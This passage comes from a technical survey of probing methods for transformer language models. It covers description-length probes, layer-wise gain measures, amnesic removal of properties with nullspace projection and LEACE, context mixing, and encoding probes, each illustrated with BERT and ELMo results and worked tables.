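*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) includes the probe's complexity in the score. Suppose Alice has the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A label to which a probe gives the probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send, so an accurate probe shortens the message. But Bob does not have the trained probe, so the message needs extra bits to account for it. The total number of bits is the description length.

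One way to calculate it, the online code, never sends the probe. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the form of the probe, its random starting weights and the training procedure, and then proceed as follows:

1. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without a probe. If there are $K$ possible labels, each one costs $\log_2 K$ bits.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on the labels sent so far. They start from the same weights and use the same data, so their probes are identical.
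3. Alice uses the probe to encode the next block of labels.
4. They train a new probe on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all $n$ labels.

If the blocks end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, and $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the description length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

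Voita and Titov's first block contained 0.1% of the data, and each later block roughly doubled the total, so the probe trained on half of the data encodes the other half.

Suppose there are 800 examples and four possible labels. Without a probe, each label takes 2 bits to encode. These invented figures show the number of bits per label when the probes read one of two layers.

| Block | Labels in the block | Bits per label, layer A | Bits per label, layer B |
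|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The description length is 200 + 100 + 100 + 120 = 520 bits for layer A and 780 bits for layer B. Even if probes trained on all 800 examples reach the same accuracy on both layers, layer B's description length is 50% longer because its probes needed more examples to learn the task.

Description length grows with the size of the dataset, so researchers often report compression instead:

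$$c = \frac{n \log_2 K}{L}$$

Sending all 800 labels without a probe would take 1,600 bits, so compression is about 3.1 for layer A and 2.1 for layer B. A compression of 1 would mean that the probe saved no bits.

The online code length can also be split into the bits needed to encode the labels and the bits needed to learn the probe. If a probe trained on all the data would need only 0.2 bits per label on either layer, the labels account for 160 bits. The remaining 360 bits for layer A and 620 bits for layer B come from learning the probe. V-information, the measure of usable information, reflects only how well the best probe in a family performs, while description length also reflects how hard that probe is to find.

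Voita and Titov also used a second method, the variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. Training then balances the probe's accuracy against the length of its description, and removes units that improve accuracy too little to justify the bits they add. The probe started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. On ELMo's first contextual layer, training left 55 and 35 units for real part-of-speech tags, but 272 and 260 for random ones. Training thus determined the probe's size, which Hewitt and Liang had searched for by hand.

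Measuring description length still requires choices about capacity. The online code depends on the form of probe that Alice and Bob agree on. For the variational code, they must also agree on which weights take fewer bits to describe. Pimentel and colleagues point out in *Pareto Probing* that a researcher could choose these code lengths to favour a particular kind of probe.

### What description length showed about ELMo

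Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a large neural probe. The table gives their online code lengths in kilobits and the selectivity calculated from their accuracies.

| Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, real tags (%) | 93.7 | 97.5 | 97.3 |
| Accuracy, random tags (%) | 96.3 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| Selectivity | −2.6 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| Description length, real tags | 173 | 96 | 115 |
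| Description length, random tags | 302 | 515 | 717 |
| Compression, real tags | 29.5 | 53.1 | 44.3 |

Layer 1 ranks first by description length, as it does by accuracy, but by a much clearer margin. The probe's accuracy differs by only 0.2 points between layers 1 and 2, while the description is 20% longer for layer 2. The accuracy ranking also changed with the random seed. Layer 1 led by 97.48% to 97.31% with one seed, and layer 2 led by 97.48% to 97.38% with another. The ranking by description length stayed the same across five seeds.

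At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. Each word has only one random tag, so a large probe can eventually memorise almost all of them, but a word can have several real tags, and layer 0 lacks the context to choose between them. The random tags still had a description length nearly twice as long in bits, which reflects how much the probe had to memorise.

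The results were also stable when Voita and Titov varied the probe. They tried one and two hidden layers with 50 to 1,000 units each, ten combinations in all. The description length for real tags ranged from 87 to 96 kilobits at layer 1 and from 107 to 116 at layer 2. Because these ranges do not overlap, they are good evidence that the ranking does not depend on the size of a neural probe. All ten probes had at least one hidden layer, so the results do not show whether the ranking also holds for linear probes.

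Selectivity is still higher at layer 2 in this experiment because the random tags are much harder to learn from that layer. The last two rows show that moving from layer 1 to layer 2 adds 202 kilobits to the description length of the random tags and 19 to that of the real tags. The description length of the real tags is a more direct measure of how easily a probe can learn parts of speech from a layer, and it is lowest at layer 1. It doesn't show how much of that ease comes from recognising words.

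Voita and Titov then scored seven edge-probing tasks on a version of ELMo. With the online code, layer 1 had the shorter description length for parts of speech, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Layer 2 had a slightly shorter one for entities (26 kilobits against 27) and relations (8.6 against 8.8). With the variational code, layer 1 had the shorter length for all seven tasks, so the codes differ only on entities and relations, where the layers are nearly equal. Nothing here suggests that coreference is a late step, although two contextual layers are too few to show much of an order.

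They also compared the trained model with one whose layers above the embeddings had random weights. The choice between description length and compression can affect this comparison. For part of speech, the description length is 462 kilobits for layer 0, 294 for the random network and 192 for the trained network's first layer, so the random network achieves 62% of the trained layer's saving over layer 0. The corresponding compression values are 24.5, 38.5 and 58.8, so the random network achieves only 41% of the trained layer's improvement. The percentages differ because compression divides by the description length, so saving the same number of bits raises compression more when the description is already short.

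### Compression in BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA

Fayyaz and colleagues distrusted mixing weights because the weights depend on vector length. They instead used the online code to score the base-size versions of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA one layer at a time. Their five tasks were dependencies, entities, semantic roles, coreference and relations. They did not test parts of speech or constituents, which are the first two steps of the pipeline order.

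Each cell below gives the compression at layer 0, at the best layer (with its number in brackets) and at layer 12.

| Task | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency | 6.0, 15.3 (8), 11.1 | 5.0, 14.1 (6), 7.3 | 6.4, 16.2 (8), 13.6 |
| Entity | 8.4, 16.9 (9), 15.6 | 9.3, 15.5 (4), 10.8 | 8.7, 16.9 (6), 14.1 |
| Semantic role | 7.9, 13.9 (7), 11.5 | 6.9, 13.3 (4), 8.4 | 8.1, 14.4 (7), 12.5 |
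| Coreference | 2.7, 4.6 (9), 4.1 | 2.7, 4.0 (9), 2.8 | 2.7, 5.9 (10), 4.8 |
| Relation | 1.5, 3.0 (9), 2.6 | 1.7, 3.0 (10), 2.3 | 1.6, 3.4 (8), 2.6 |

In BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA, compression rises from layer 0 to a peak and then falls towards the top layer. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the fall comes from the training tasks. BERT and XLNet have to recover the original tokens at the last layer, which may push out more abstract information. The researchers consider ELECTRA's task more dependent on context, but its compression falls further than BERT's for entities, coreference and relations.

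To compare the tasks, they calculated a centre of gravity with each layer's compression $c^{(\ell)}$ in place of its mixing weight:

$$\bar{E}_c[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \cdot c^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=0}^{L} c^{(\ell)}}$$

Calculated from the compressions in their appendix, BERT's centres of gravity are 6.32 for semantic roles, 6.52 for dependencies, 6.53 for coreference, 6.55 for entities and 6.62 for relations. This order differs from the pipeline order because semantic roles come before dependencies and coreference is in the middle, 0.01 layers above dependencies. All five tasks lie within 0.3 layers.

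The formula makes such small differences almost inevitable. If compression were the same at every layer, the centre of gravity would be 6, the middle of the model. Suppose instead that compression rises evenly from 10 at layer 0 to 16 at layer 12. The centre of gravity is then

$$\frac{\sum_{\ell=0}^{12} \ell\,(10 + 0.5\,\ell)}{\sum_{\ell=0}^{12} (10 + 0.5\,\ell)} = \frac{1105}{169} \approx 6.5$$

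The top layer compresses the labels 60% better than the bottom one, but the result moves by only half a layer, because each layer's compression includes everything a probe could already achieve with layer 0. Some of that comes from knowing which labels are common, which requires no vector. This large shared part pulls every task's result towards the middle layers.

The same data give a different order when the compression shared by all layers is removed. The next table, calculated from Fayyaz and colleagues' results for BERT, compares their summary with two alternatives. The first subtracts layer 0's compression from every layer's before averaging. The second applies the expected-layer formula to the bits each layer saves compared with the layer below it, up to the best layer.

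| Task | Centre of gravity | Centre after subtracting layer 0 | Expected layer of the bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency | 6.5 | 7.0 | 2.4 |
| Entity | 6.5 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| Semantic role | 6.3 | 7.0 | 2.6 |
| Relation | 6.6 | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| Coreference | 6.5 | 7.9 | 4.3 |

When the scoring accounts for what the probe has to learn, coreference comes last in BERT by both measures. At layer 1, the probes have made 47% of their total saving for dependencies and 42% for semantic roles, but only 19% for coreference. The values for dependencies and semantic roles are too close to rank without knowing how much they vary between runs.

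Each probe reads a single layer and cannot combine it with lower ones, so these figures are not expected layers in the original sense. Semantic roles also have about 599,000 training examples, while relations have fewer than 7,000. If the first block is 0.1% of the data, the first relation probe learns from about seven examples, although there are 19 possible labels. The extra bits needed while the probe is still learning are therefore a much larger share of the description length for relations than for semantic roles, and may affect which layers look best.

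Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that linguistic information is concentrated in lower layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in higher layers in ELECTRA. Their results support this for XLNet, whose centre of gravity is lower than BERT's for all five tasks, but only partly for ELECTRA. ELECTRA's centre of gravity is clearly higher than BERT's for coreference (6.8) and dependencies (6.7), almost the same for semantic roles and relations, and lower for entities.

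### Linear and non-linear probes on newer models

Changing the kind of probe can change the trend across layers as well as the scores. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (another version is titled *Echoes of BERT*), Li and Subramani (2025) trained several kinds of probe on 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using texts in six languages. The probes predicted either a word's lemma (its dictionary form) or its inflection. For "walked", the lemma is "walk" and the inflection is the past tense.

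With a linear probe, accuracy for lemmas was between 80% and 100% in the first layers and then declined with depth. It fell most in DeBERTa-v3-large, a later relative of BERT, from about 90% to 30%, and much less in Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters. A neural probe with 64 hidden units scored higher, and its accuracy fell less. Some of the apparent loss of word identity is therefore a change in how the model encodes it, and a researcher who used only linear probes would overestimate the loss.

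For inflection, accuracy stayed between 90% and 100% at every layer in most languages, and the neural probe did no better than the linear one. Li and Subramani conclude that models encode inflection linearly at every layer. These results show no best layer for inflection that could change with the probe's capacity.

They also tried random forests, which combine many decision trees. With these, accuracy for inflection was lower and declined toward the upper layers. Each tree usually tests one number of the vector at a time, so a forest may be less accurate when the information is spread over many numbers, which a linear probe can add up. So whether inflection seems to fade in the upper layers depends on the kind of probe, and a more complicated probe is not always better at finding a property.

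The contrast between lemmas and inflections may arise partly because lemmas are harder to predict. There are thousands of lemmas but few inflectional categories, so the probe has far fewer training examples of each lemma, and Li and Subramani found that rare words were the hardest to classify. A small loss of information could then lower the probe's score much more for lemmas than for inflections.

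The decline for lemmas could also affect selectivity. If words become harder to identify with depth, random labels attached to words become harder to memorise, as they did between ELMo's two layers. Selectivity for inflection could then rise towards the top of a model while accuracy stayed the same, so ranking layers by selectivity would place inflection high in the model even though accuracy favoured no layer.

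## Is a property computed where it is most readable, where it is gained or where it is used?

In a hand-built pipeline, part-of-speech tagging happens in the program that adds the tags, even though every later program can also read them. In *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022) apply this reasoning to BERT. They argue that if BERT works like a pipeline, a property belongs at the layer that adds the information, which may be far below the layer where a probe reads it most accurately.

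### What a layer adds to the one below

Kunz and Kuhlmann compare each layer either with layer 0 or with the layer just below it. If $A_\ell$ is the accuracy of a probe that reads layer $\ell$, the gain over layer 0 is $A_\ell - A_0$, and the local gain is $A_\ell - A_{\ell-1}$. The gain over layer 0 always peaks at the same layer as accuracy, because it subtracts the same number from every layer's accuracy. The local gain is largest where the accuracy curve rises most steeply.

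Both measures have a conditional version, based on Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing, in which the probe also receives the vector of the layer used for comparison. If $A_{\ell,k}$ is the accuracy of a probe that reads layers $\ell$ and $k$ joined end to end, the conditional gain over layer 0 is $A_{\ell,0} - A_0$, and the conditional local gain is

$$g_\ell = A_{\ell,\ell-1} - A_{\ell-1}$$

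Some tasks leave more room for improvement than others, so they also calculate each layer's share of all the positive gains:

$$e_\ell = \frac{\max(0, g_\ell)}{\sum_{k=1}^{L} \max(0, g_k)}$$

The following invented example has four layers above layer 0, where accuracy is 80%.

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88 | 91 | 92 | 90 |
| Accuracy when joined to layer 0 | 89 | 92 | 94 | 93 |
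| Accuracy when joined to the layer below | 89 | 92 | 93 | 93 |
| Gain over layer 0 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 10 |
| Conditional gain over layer 0 | 9 | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| Local gain | 8 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Conditional local gain | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Share of the conditional local gains | 56% | 25% | 13% | 6% |

The property is most readable at layer 3, but more than half of the gain comes at layer 1. At layer 4, accuracy falls by 2 points but the conditional local gain is positive, because the joined probe can still read from layer 3 the information that layer 4 has lost.

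### Usual and unusual parts of speech

Kunz and Kuhlmann applied these measures to seven 12-layer BERT models, trained separately on Czech, English, Finnish, German, Hebrew, Swedish and Turkish. Their probe had one hidden layer of 64 units, and they averaged its accuracy over ten random seeds. The probe's training data for each language came from 1,000 sentences of Universal Dependencies.

They chose two pairs of tasks in which one task should come before the other. In the first pair, the probe predicts a word's part of speech, and they scored it separately on words with their most frequent tag and words with a less frequent one. For example, "brand" is usually a noun, but in "they brand the cattle" it is a verb. Hewitt and colleagues had suggested that deeper layers might best represent such cases.

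In the second pair, the probe predicts the position in the sentence of either a word's head (its syntactic parent) or the head's head (its grandparent). Finding a grandparent takes two steps through the syntax tree, so Kunz and Kuhlmann expected it to come later.

The table shows the layer at which each measure is highest, averaged over the seven models.

| Measure | Usual tag | Unusual tag | Parent | Grandparent |
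|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, or gain over layer 0 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| Conditional gain over layer 0 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Local gain | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Conditional local gain | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Unusual tags come about two and a half layers after usual ones when scored by accuracy, as expected, but one layer before them when scored by local gain. In five of the seven models, the largest local gain for unusual tags is at a lower layer than for usual tags, and in the other two it is at the same layer.

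The reversal makes sense if most unusual tags need only a little context. The word "they" is enough to suggest that the following "brand" is a verb, and layer 1 is the first layer that can combine information from the two words. Kunz and Kuhlmann similarly conclude that the most important features for these tasks are surprisingly shallow. Later layers still improve the prediction of unusual tags, so accuracy peaks at a later layer.

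Probes read these properties best in the middle layers, but most of the information in those layers was already available a few layers below.

### How firm the two orders are

The layer with the largest gain is a crude summary, so Kunz and Kuhlmann also added up the lowest layers' shares of the gain. A task with a larger total counts as earlier. These are the averages for the conditional local gains, in per cent.

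| Layers counted | Usual tag | Unusual tag | Parent | Grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 35 | 20 | 16 |
| 1 and 2 | 54 | 62 | 47 | 40 |
| 1 to 3 | 76 | 77 | 67 | 61 |

If every layer contributed equally, the first three would supply 25%. They supply far more than that for all four tasks.

For parts of speech, the reversed order almost disappears when the first three layers are counted. In four of the seven models, these layers supply more of the gain for usual tags than for unusual ones. The data support the claim that unusual tags get a larger boost from the first layer, but not the broader claim that BERT finishes computing them earlier.

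Part of the reversal may also come from noise, because the formula sets negative gains to zero but keeps positive ones, including those that arise by chance. If chance adds 0.2 points at each of four upper layers, these 0.8 points make up 4% of the summed gains when the real gains total 20 points, but 29% when they total 2. Usual tags have smaller gains because the probe already predicts them well from layer 0, so noise would shift more of their share towards the upper layers and make them look later than they are. Averaging over ten seeds reduces the noise from training the probe, but not the noise from the choice of sentences.

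For parents and grandparents, the expected order holds on average for each grouping of layers. But the 5.6-point difference over the first three layers is about as large as its standard error across the seven models, so it could be due to chance. In Hebrew, the main exception, the first three layers supply only 27% of the gain for parents but 51% for grandparents.

Kunz and Kuhlmann did not compare parts of speech with syntactic ancestors, because only the tasks within a pair have the same structure. With that caveat, parts of speech come first in the averages, at 76% and 77% against 67% and 61% for syntactic ancestors, which agrees with the lower part of the pipeline order.

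No grouping of layers gave the same order of tasks in all seven models, for either pair. Kunz and Kuhlmann consider this a reason to question how general such findings are, and even the validity of probing as a whole. They do not attribute the differences to the languages, because the models also differed in training data and other training details.

Kunz and Kuhlmann also warn that local gains assume that information builds up from one layer to the next. Residual connections let information bypass a layer's computations, so a property could become harder to read at one layer and easier again at the next, and the recovery would count as a new gain. If this happened often, all the local measures would be less meaningful. The shares also ignore losses, which they suggest measuring by applying the same formulas to the layers in reverse order.

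### Local gains and cumulative probes

The differential scores from 2019 also measure gains, but they compare a layer with all the layers below it instead of only the one directly below. If layer 5 loses information that layer 4 had, and layer 6 restores it, the local gain at layer 6 is positive. The differential score at layer 6 should be close to zero, because the cumulative probe for layer 5 still has access to layer 4. Differential scores are therefore less vulnerable to the problem with residual connections.

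Despite this difference, most of the improvement is in the lower layers by both kinds of score. Tenney and colleagues found the highest differential scores for many tasks in the first 7 of BERT-large's 24 layers, a little over a quarter of the model. In the seven smaller BERTs, on average, between 61% and 77% of the local gains occur in the first quarter of the model. This concentration is therefore unlikely to come from comparing each layer only with its neighbour.

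Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts, while Kunz and Kuhlmann ask whether the probing tasks measure anything as high-level as researchers assume. Both could be right, because a task can consist mostly of easy examples and still include some hard ones.

On average, the largest gain comes at the same layer for parents and grandparents, just as it came at layer 1 for most of the 2019 tasks. In both studies, any order among tasks that share a layer has to come from the smaller gains at higher layers.

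### Removing a property from the vectors

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed linguistic properties from BERT-base and measured how well the model could still predict words, to test which properties it uses.

Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection, works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Remove from every vector the directions that the probe relies on.
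3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors and remove its directions too.
4. Stop when a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most frequent label.

For a property with two values, the probe has a single weight vector $\theta$, and step 2 multiplies each vector by the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{\theta\theta^\top}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}$$

If the probe reads the property only from the vector's first number, this sets that number to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

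Removing directions can harm predictions even if the property does not matter, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In another check, they gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the property can explain the damage.

They ran the experiments in two settings. In the masked setting, BERT has to predict a hidden word from its context, as it did in training. In the unmasked setting, the input includes the word, and BERT only has to reproduce it, which it does correctly 94% of the time. Most probing studies, including the one from 2019, use unmasked text.

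The next table shows the results in the masked setting when they removed the property from BERT's final vectors. All figures are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most frequent label | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 84.4 | 31.8 | 57.0 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Named entity | 90.7 | 86.1 | 57.7 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
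| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 59.3 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 58.5 | 57.7 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

A probe can read the start of a phrase about as accurately as the part of speech. But removing information about phrase starts lowers BERT's word-prediction accuracy by less than one point, while removing information about part of speech lowers it by almost 24. In the unmasked setting, removing phrase boundaries raised that accuracy slightly. Across the six properties they tested in that setting, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal.

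Removing part-of-speech information mainly reduces BERT's accuracy on function words. Accuracy dropped from 82% to 17% for determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. BERT often replaced a function word with a content word, for example predicting "rotate" instead of "and". It seems to rely on part of speech to decide that a function word belongs in the gap, but much less to choose among nouns.

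### Removing it layer by layer

Elazar and colleagues then removed each property from one layer at a time and let the remaining layers run as usual. They measured the effect on word prediction at the final layer and subtracted the effect of removing random directions.

In the masked setting, removing part-of-speech information did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12. Removing named-entity information did the most damage at layer 4. Removing information about where a phrase starts mattered most at layers 5 and 7, though the loss was small, and removing information about where a phrase ends mattered most at layer 6.

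Part of speech therefore peaks at the lowest layer, as in the pipeline order, but phrases come after entities instead of before them. The part-of-speech peak, at layer 3, is also far from where a probe would locate the property, since probes in the masked setting read part of speech accurately only towards the last layers. If the removal worked as intended, BERT depends on this information many layers before a probe can read it well.

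The results were very different in the unmasked setting, where removing part of speech did the most harm at layer 11, reducing word prediction by 41 points. Removing entities also did the most harm at layer 11, with a loss of 31 points. Elazar and colleagues think the entity result broadly fits the pipeline claim but the part-of-speech result contradicts it, because the 2019 study had placed part of speech in the lower layers. They note that the 2019 study analysed mainly BERT-large, while they used BERT-base.

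However, a large effect at layer 11 does not show that layer 11 computes the property. When researchers remove information from layer 2, ten more layers can recover it from the word itself or its neighbours, but after a removal at layer 11, only one layer can. Removal would therefore have the largest effect near the top even if BERT used the property equally at every layer.

Elazar and colleagues' own data on recovery support this explanation for the unmasked setting. After removing part of speech from one layer, they trained new probes on the layers above. These probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual when the removal was at one of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points less accurate when it was at a higher layer.

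In the masked setting, by contrast, later probes reached only 33% to 42% accuracy after removal at layer 2, not far above the 32% from always guessing the most frequent tag. This is possibly because a masked token carries no word from which later layers could work out the part of speech again. The masked results are therefore better evidence of early use, since the damage at a low layer lasts through the many layers that follow.

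Elazar and colleagues advise against comparing effect sizes between the two settings, because the number of directions removed differs. Their method removes only what a linear probe can find, and it may also remove features that merely tend to occur with the property. Probes on later layers were sometimes more accurate after the removal than before. For these reasons, they urge caution about treating the results as causal.

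### Gentler ways to remove a property

Iterative nullspace projection can remove far more than its target. Removing coarse part of speech from BERT's 768-dimensional masked vectors meant removing 240 directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the removals at BERT's output with two methods that remove less.

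For each label, mean projection subtracts the average of all the other vectors from the label's average vector and removes the resulting direction, so it removes 12 directions for 12 parts of speech. LEACE also removed 12, and is mathematically proven to leave no linear probe able to detect the property. The table shows how removing coarse part of speech affects the prediction of masked words, which is 57.0% accurate without removal.

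| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy without part of speech | Accuracy without random directions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative nullspace projection | 240 | 33.3 | 54.3 | 21.0 |
| Mean projection | 12 | 48.6 | 56.9 | 8.3 |
| LEACE | 12 | 50.4 | 56.7 | 6.3 |

BERT still does worse without part-of-speech information, so the finding that it uses the property still holds. But the drop in performance is less than half as large with the gentler methods, which suggests that much of the original drop came from losing other information.

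For dependency labels, the original method gives no evidence that BERT uses them. Removing random directions cut accuracy to 9.2%, lower than the 17.0% left after removing the labels. With mean projection, removing the labels lowered accuracy more than removing random directions did, to 44.6% compared with 56.7%. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that the gentler methods can reveal a link between a property and BERT's behaviour that the original method hides.

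They reported a single run and did not repeat the layer-by-layer experiment, so the peaks at layers 3, 4 and 11 still depend on the original method. If that method does more unintended damage at some layers than at others, the peaks could move. Subtracting the effect of removing random directions corrects for the number of directions removed, but a probe's later directions are not random and may contain other information that BERT needs.

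### How grammatical number reaches the verb

The question of where a model uses a property can have a clearer answer when it is limited to one task. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) chose a task that BERT cannot solve without grammatical number. In "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", they mask "goes" and check whether BERT gives a higher probability to "goes" than to "go". To do so reliably, BERT must use the number of "boy", which is singular, rather than that of "keys", which is plural.

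Linear probes could decode grammatical number almost perfectly from nouns and unmasked verbs at every layer of BERT-base, so their accuracy doesn't show which layer computes number. A probe trained on nouns and verbs together was also almost perfect, which might suggest that BERT encodes number the same way for both.

Lasri and colleagues then removed the directions that the probes had found and tested BERT on the agreement task. They found that BERT relies on a linear encoding of number, with separate directions for nouns and verbs. They also removed the directions at different layers and found that number information passes from the noun to the verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other tokens in the sentence.

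Number is readable from "boy" at layer 0 but reaches the masked verb only several layers later, in the middle of the model. Where BERT computes number has no single answer in this example, because the layer depends on which token the researcher probes.

Lasri and colleagues describe readability as necessary for use but not sufficient. They also used iterative nullspace projection, so they too may have removed other information along with the property. The risk is probably smaller in their study, because number has only two values and each round removes just one direction.

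### Context mixing compared with probing

Researchers can block the flow of information between two tokens instead of removing a property. In *context mixing*, a layer brings information from other tokens into a token's vector. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) measured this with a method called Value Zeroing.

In self-attention, each token has a value vector, which holds the information that it passes to others, and separate vectors that determine the attention weights. Value Zeroing sets the value vector of token $j$ to zero at one layer and leaves the weights alone. It then compares the layer's new output for token $i$ with the original:

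$$C_{i,j} = 1 - \cos\big(h_i^{\neg j},\, h_i\big)$$

Here $h_i$ is the normal output and $h_i^{\neg j}$ is the output without the contribution of token $j$. A large value means that token $i$ depends heavily on token $j$ at that layer. The comparison uses the output of the whole layer, so it includes the feed-forward network and the residual connections.

The researchers tested this on sentences in which one word determines the right answer for a masked word. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", they masked "do" and measured how much its vector depended on "pictures". They also trained probes to predict singular or plural from the masked token's vector at each layer. They scored the probes by compression, Voita and Titov's measure of how easily a probe can learn the labels.

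The two measures agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation across layers of 0.65 for the original BERT and 0.64 for a version fine-tuned on the agreement task. In the fine-tuned model, compression rose from 1.52 to 1.72 at layer 4 and from 2.03 to 2.45 at layer 9. The masked token also drew more strongly on the deciding word at those two layers.

The jumps are better evidence than the correlation. Compression rose steadily through the layers because the masked token keeps the information it has already received, so any score that tends to increase with depth would correlate with it. Information that arrives at layer 4 should appear as a gain in compression at layer 4, so the natural comparison is between context mixing and the gain at each layer. Two matching jumps in one fine-tuned model support a link between context mixing and these gains, but only a comparison across all layers would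 test it properly.

Gradient-based scores gave the opposite result, with correlations between −0.77 and −1.00. These scores estimate how strongly BERT's prediction responds to small changes in a token's vector at a given layer. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* treats the negative correlations as a sign that gradients are unreliable for comparing layers.

A less damaging explanation is that changing the vector of "pictures" may matter less once the masked token has received its number. Gradients would then be high in the early layers, where the information is still at "pictures", and low in the upper layers, where the probe on the masked token does best. On this view, both methods track the same transfer, gradients at its source and probes at its destination.

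Value Zeroing also shows only that one vector depends on another, and BERT might not use everything it mixes in. To check this, the researchers combined the scores from all layers and compared them with the effect of deleting each word from the input. The correlations were 0.26 for the original model and 0.31 for the fine-tuned one, the highest of any method they tried, but they leave much of the model's behaviour unexplained.

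### Predicting the vectors from the properties

Even a property that BERT uses may account for only a small part of its vectors. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, measure that part with an encoding probe, which reverses the usual direction of probing. It receives linguistic properties and predicts the model's vector. The score is the share of the variation in the vectors that the prediction fails to explain:

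$$UV = \frac{SS_{\mathrm{res}}}{SS_{\mathrm{tot}}}$$

$SS_{\mathrm{res}}$ is the sum of the squared prediction errors, and $SS_{\mathrm{tot}}$ is the total squared variation. Shen and colleagues train one probe with all the properties and others that each leave out one group. Suppose the full set leaves 40% of the variation unexplained, leaving out syntax raises this to 45%, and leaving out word identity raises it to 55%. Syntax then explains 5 percentage points of the variation that the other properties cannot, and word identity explains 15.

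One study compared syntactic features with word identity in BERT-base and in models of speech. The syntactic features included parts of speech, dependency labels and a word's depth in the syntax tree. Word identity was represented by fastText vectors, which contain no information about the sentence. At every layer of BERT, leaving out either group worsened the results, and leaving out word identity worsened them more. BERT's vectors therefore contain syntactic information that the fastText vectors lack.

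This measure can give very different results from ordinary probing, as it did for a speech model fine-tuned to recognise speakers. In the model's top layers, an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds with some success, but the sounds contributed almost nothing to predicting the vectors, which depended almost entirely on who was speaking. A probe needs only a small, consistent difference between vectors to read a property, so good accuracy does not mean that the layer mainly encodes that property.

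The comparison between syntax and word identity is less secure than the finding that both contribute. The word vectors have 100 dimensions, and larger groups of features tend to explain more. When Shen and colleagues reduced the vectors to 25 dimensions in a speech model, the vectors kept only about 57% of their contribution. The two groups also overlap, since a linear classifier could predict a word's part of speech from its fastText vector 63% of the time. When the researchers leave out one group at a time, whatever the two groups share counts towards neither.

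Shen and colleagues point out that their probe is observational, so it cannot show which information BERT uses. Because they treat syntax as a single group, their results by layer also cannot show whether parts of speech come before dependencies. Researchers could test that order with an encoding probe by leaving out each property separately and comparing its contribution across layers.

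## Does the order belong to the tasks or to the examples?

Some probing tasks involve more text than others. A probe for entities may have to label the single word "Disney", while a probe for coreference has to link "Disney" to an "it" later in the sentence. If BERT connects nearby words in its lower layers and distant words in its upper layers, tasks with longer examples will have higher expected layers, regardless of the linguistic knowledge they require.

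Slobodkin and colleagues examined this possibility in 2021. They reproduced the 2019 findings on BERT-base for the seven tasks other than part of speech, but argued that researchers who ignore the length of the examples can reach contradictory conclusions about where BERT handles a task.

### Context length

They define context length as the number of tokens in the shortest span a model must process to make the prediction. This span is the marked span in tasks that have only one, and runs from the start of the earlier span to the end of the later one in tasks that have two. The table gives context lengths for "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", counting each word as one token.

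| Task | Marked span or spans | Context length |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | "brand" | 1 |
| Entity | "Disney" | 1 |
| Dependency | "global", "brand" | 2 |
| Constituent | "is a global brand" | 4 |
| Coreference | "Disney", "it" | 4 |
| Semantic role | "is", "The important thing about Disney" | 6 |

Context length also varies within a task. In "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes", the dependency between "spicy" and "dishes" has a context length of 2, and the one between "senators" and "avoid" has a length of 6.

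Slobodkin and colleagues sorted each task's test examples into ranges of context length, such as three to five tokens and nine or more. They calculated an expected layer for each range. Longer contexts tended to have higher expected layers.

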